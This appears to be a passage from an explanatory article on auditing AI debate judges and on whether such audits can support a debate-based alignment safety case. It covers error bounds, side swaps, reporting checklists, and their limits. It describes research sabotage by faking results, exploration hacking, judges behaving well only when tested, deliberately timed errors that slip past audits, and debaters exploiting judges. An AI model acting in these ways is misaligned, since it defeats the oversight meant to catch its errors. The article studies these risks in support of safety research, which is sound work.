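| Test | Accuracy of the most common answer | Questions with all four agreeing | Accuracy when all four agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
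| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |

Requiring agreement improved accuracy on every test, but how often the models agreed was a poor predictor of how many errors remained. They agreed about as often on MMLU-Pro as on OlympiadBench, yet their unanimous answers were wrong four times as often on MMLU-Pro.

Liu also examined the six GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two of the answers were right, but in a format that the grading program did not recognise. On the other four, the models all chose the same method or convention. For example, all four made the same assumption when counting a particle's revolutions in an accelerator and got 2,500 instead of 3,536.

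*Rehearse* (2026) applies the policy to a judge that predicts which of two proposed changes to an automated research project will work. The judge reads the changes in both orders and abstains if its verdicts differ. The remaining verdicts were right 79.5% of the time, or 84.2% with the paper's improved method, so the error rates were 20.5% and 15.8%.

Strict requirements can also leave most questions unanswered. Prasad and Nguyen's AI judges were unanimous on only 23 of 60 debates, so requiring unanimity would have left the other 62% without a verdict.

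### Adding reruns and more judges

To learn more about why the verdicts clash, the auditor could rerun the first debate on each question and ask a second judge to rule on the original transcript. Each question would then have four verdicts: the original, one from the side swap, one from the rerun and one from the second judge.

Suppose the original verdict clashes with each of the other three on 100 questions. Each comparison implies at least 100 errors, but the auditor can't always add these to get 300. If all the clashes fall on the same 100 questions, a wrong original verdict on each would explain them, so the minimum is 100 errors in 1,600 verdicts, or 6.25%. If they fall on 300 different questions, the minimum is 300 errors, or 18.75%. The three clash rates are the same in both cases, so the auditor has to count the minority verdicts on each question to find the minimum.

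The earlier minimum of 12.5% still holds for the first judge's verdicts on the original and swapped debates. The 6.25% minimum is lower because it divides the same 100 errors by twice as many verdicts. An auditor should therefore say which verdicts each minimum covers.

Clash rates can also be hard to compare if the auditor runs some checks more often than others. *Jagged Judges* repeated each judgment ten times unchanged and ten times with a random string in the prompt, but swapped the order of the arguments only once. In the paper's five-item worked example, one changed verdict gives a rate of 2% for the plain repeats (1 in 50) and 20% for the order swap (1 in 5).

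Rerunning each question makes its average score more precise but can't make up for having few questions. In Miller's example, where difficulty varies evenly from very easy to impossible, six runs per question reduce the variance of the overall average score by five ninths, and no number of runs could reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this could change a model's expected score on the same questions, for example from 67% to 75%.

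An auditor who accepts only answers that pass several checks also has to consider whether the checks miss the same errors. Suppose each of three checks catches 90% of wrong answers. If they miss errors independently, only 0.1% of wrong answers pass all three, but if they all miss the same ones, 10% do. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a disease has no definitive test. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that ignoring such overlaps can bias estimates of the tests' accuracy.

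### What to put in the report

To report a single error rate, the auditor has to assume something about the 300 stable answers. The table shows how much the rate depends on that assumption.

| Assumption | m | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the stable answers are right | 0 | 12.5% |
| Errors are independent, with the same chance (below half) in every debate | about 9 | 14.6% |
| 10% of stable answers are wrong, as on a test set with known answers | 30 | 20% |
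| 40% are wrong, because the real questions are harder than the test set | 120 | 42.5% |
| No assumption | 0 to 300 | 12.5% to 87.5% |

Medical and veterinary researchers have a checklist, STARD-BLCM, for reporting a test's accuracy when they had no definitive test to compare it with. *Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis* uses it to assess published studies. A similar checklist for debate audits could require:

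- the design, including how the auditor chose the questions, what changed between runs, and whether anyone had used these checks to train or choose the judge
- the minimum error rate, with its interval and the verdicts it covers
- the assumption behind any single estimate, and the evidence for it
- the error rate if that assumption is false

From these checks, the auditor could report that at least 12.5% of the verdicts were wrong and that the error rate on similar questions is probably at least 10%. The auditor could also give an estimate of 14.6%, which assumes that errors are independent, and add that the rate could be almost 90% if they are not.

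The auditor should also state the assumption that every question has exactly one right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that disagreement might mean the test is faulty, and that an answer key can also be wrong. If two judges contradict the key, logic alone can't show whether the mistake is in their answers or in the key.

If experts can settle a few of the questions, they should check stable answers, because the auditor already knows that half the verdicts on the unstable ones are wrong. Suppose they check 60 of the 300 stable answers at random and find three wrong. Then probably between 1% and 14% of the stable answers are wrong, which would put the error rate for the 800 verdicts between about 13% and 23%.

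### What a safety case needs

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and produces something like a research paper. The main danger they consider is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Their argument makes four claims:

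1. Debate training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Training continues while the system is in use, so its error rate never rises above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

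The second and third claims need an upper limit on the error rate, but the audit's side swaps show only that the rate is at most 87.5%. Side swaps are better for setting a lower limit, which can disprove a claim that errors are rare but can't support one.

The two error rates also measure different things. Buhl and colleagues' error rate is the share of the system's own answers that are wrong, while the audit counts the judge's mistakes in debates where one side had to defend a false answer. The judge's mistakes affect the system through training. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones.

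For example, an erratic judge might be wrong 40% of the time on every question, while a steady judge is always wrong on 5% of questions and always right on the rest. The erratic judge has a flip rate of 48%, but true answers still earn more reward on average than false ones on every question. The steady judge never flips and has a much lower error rate, but it trains the system to give false answers on that 5%.

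### Testing the four claims

Cross-play can provide evidence against the first claim. Suppose X and Y come from the same training process, and X wins from both sides on 80 of the 100 unstable questions. X then wins 57.5% of all debates, so Y could do better by copying X's strategy. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and training its opponent further to see whether the frozen debater's reward falls. They want to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them. An even score between X and Y can't rule this out, because both might be avoiding the same strategies.

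The second claim depends partly on the judge, which in the sketch is an AI system that imitates human judges. The developer has to show that people judge accurately enough and that the imitation matches them. An auditor could test the match directly by giving the same debates to people and to the imitation and measuring how often they agree. But the imitation might behave well only when it is being tested, and Buhl and colleagues consider deliberate misrepresentation the main risk. Current models may also imitate people poorly, since in Carro and colleagues' study the AI judges' accuracy depended much more on their starting beliefs than the human judges' did.

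Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether people judge accurately by running trial debates in areas with known answers, such as maths, though they note that the results may not carry over to other areas. Elasky and colleagues present their experiment on code and logic as a test of a narrower requirement, that debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal than one-sided argument. It did in three of their five pairings. Kenton and colleagues are more pessimistic about training. They expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge under current models and protocols unless developers restrict them.

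For the third claim, the auditor could repeat the checks while the system is in use. A sudden rise in clashes would show that something had changed. A constant rate would be weaker evidence of no change, because m could be growing.

The fourth claim depends mainly on what the system can do. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, then ask how many errors sabotage would require. Suppose it requires ten bad actions in one run, and the system makes ten errors across ten runs totalling 10,000 actions. Random errors would almost never all fall in the same run, but a system that chose when to err could put all ten there. An audit of the average error rate would give the same result in both cases. UK AISI, the government institute that produced the sketch, raises the problem of deliberately timed errors in its research agenda, noting that standard theory treats the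 remaining failures as random.

### Repeated debates about the final paper

The sketch adds a check on the agent's final paper, which the company uses only if it passes all n debates. This is the same policy as accepting only stable answers, and consistent errors can get through it in the same way. If a false paper has a 98% chance of passing each debate, as with the 100-step argument in the earlier model, it has an 82% chance of passing ten in a row.

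Repeating the debate would limit the error rate if the company knew that every false paper had at least some minimum chance of failing each time. Li and colleagues' protocol provides such a minimum if the people judging the final claims are right. With the minimum of 1 in 64 from the earlier example, a false paper could still have an 85% chance of passing all ten debates. The protocol's guarantee holds for each question, whereas the guarantee of prover-estimator debate, which Buhl and colleagues had in mind, holds only on average over many questions. This difference matters if a system can choose which questions to get wrong.

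### Criticisms and later work

Buhl and colleagues say that their argument is not strong with current techniques. Three of them also co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which considers how to combine many pieces of evidence into one safety assessment. Ten research papers that each suggest a system is safe may all rely on the same mistaken assumption, which would make their combined evidence weaker than it looks. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods do not yet have a good way to account for this. The same problem would arise if a developer treated a side swap, a rerun and a second judge's verdict as independent evidence of safety when combining them.

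Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for focusing on the decision to deploy a system. They argue that aerospace engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests are only part of the argument for their safety. By that standard, an audit of a finished judge would come too late to be the main evidence, and the developer would also need to explain how its choice of questions, debaters and training rewards had reduced the risk of consistent errors.

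Even a very low error rate would leave some risks. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can follow the rules and argue honestly while disclosing information in the transcript that they should have withheld. None of the checks would detect this disclosure, and all the verdicts could be correct.
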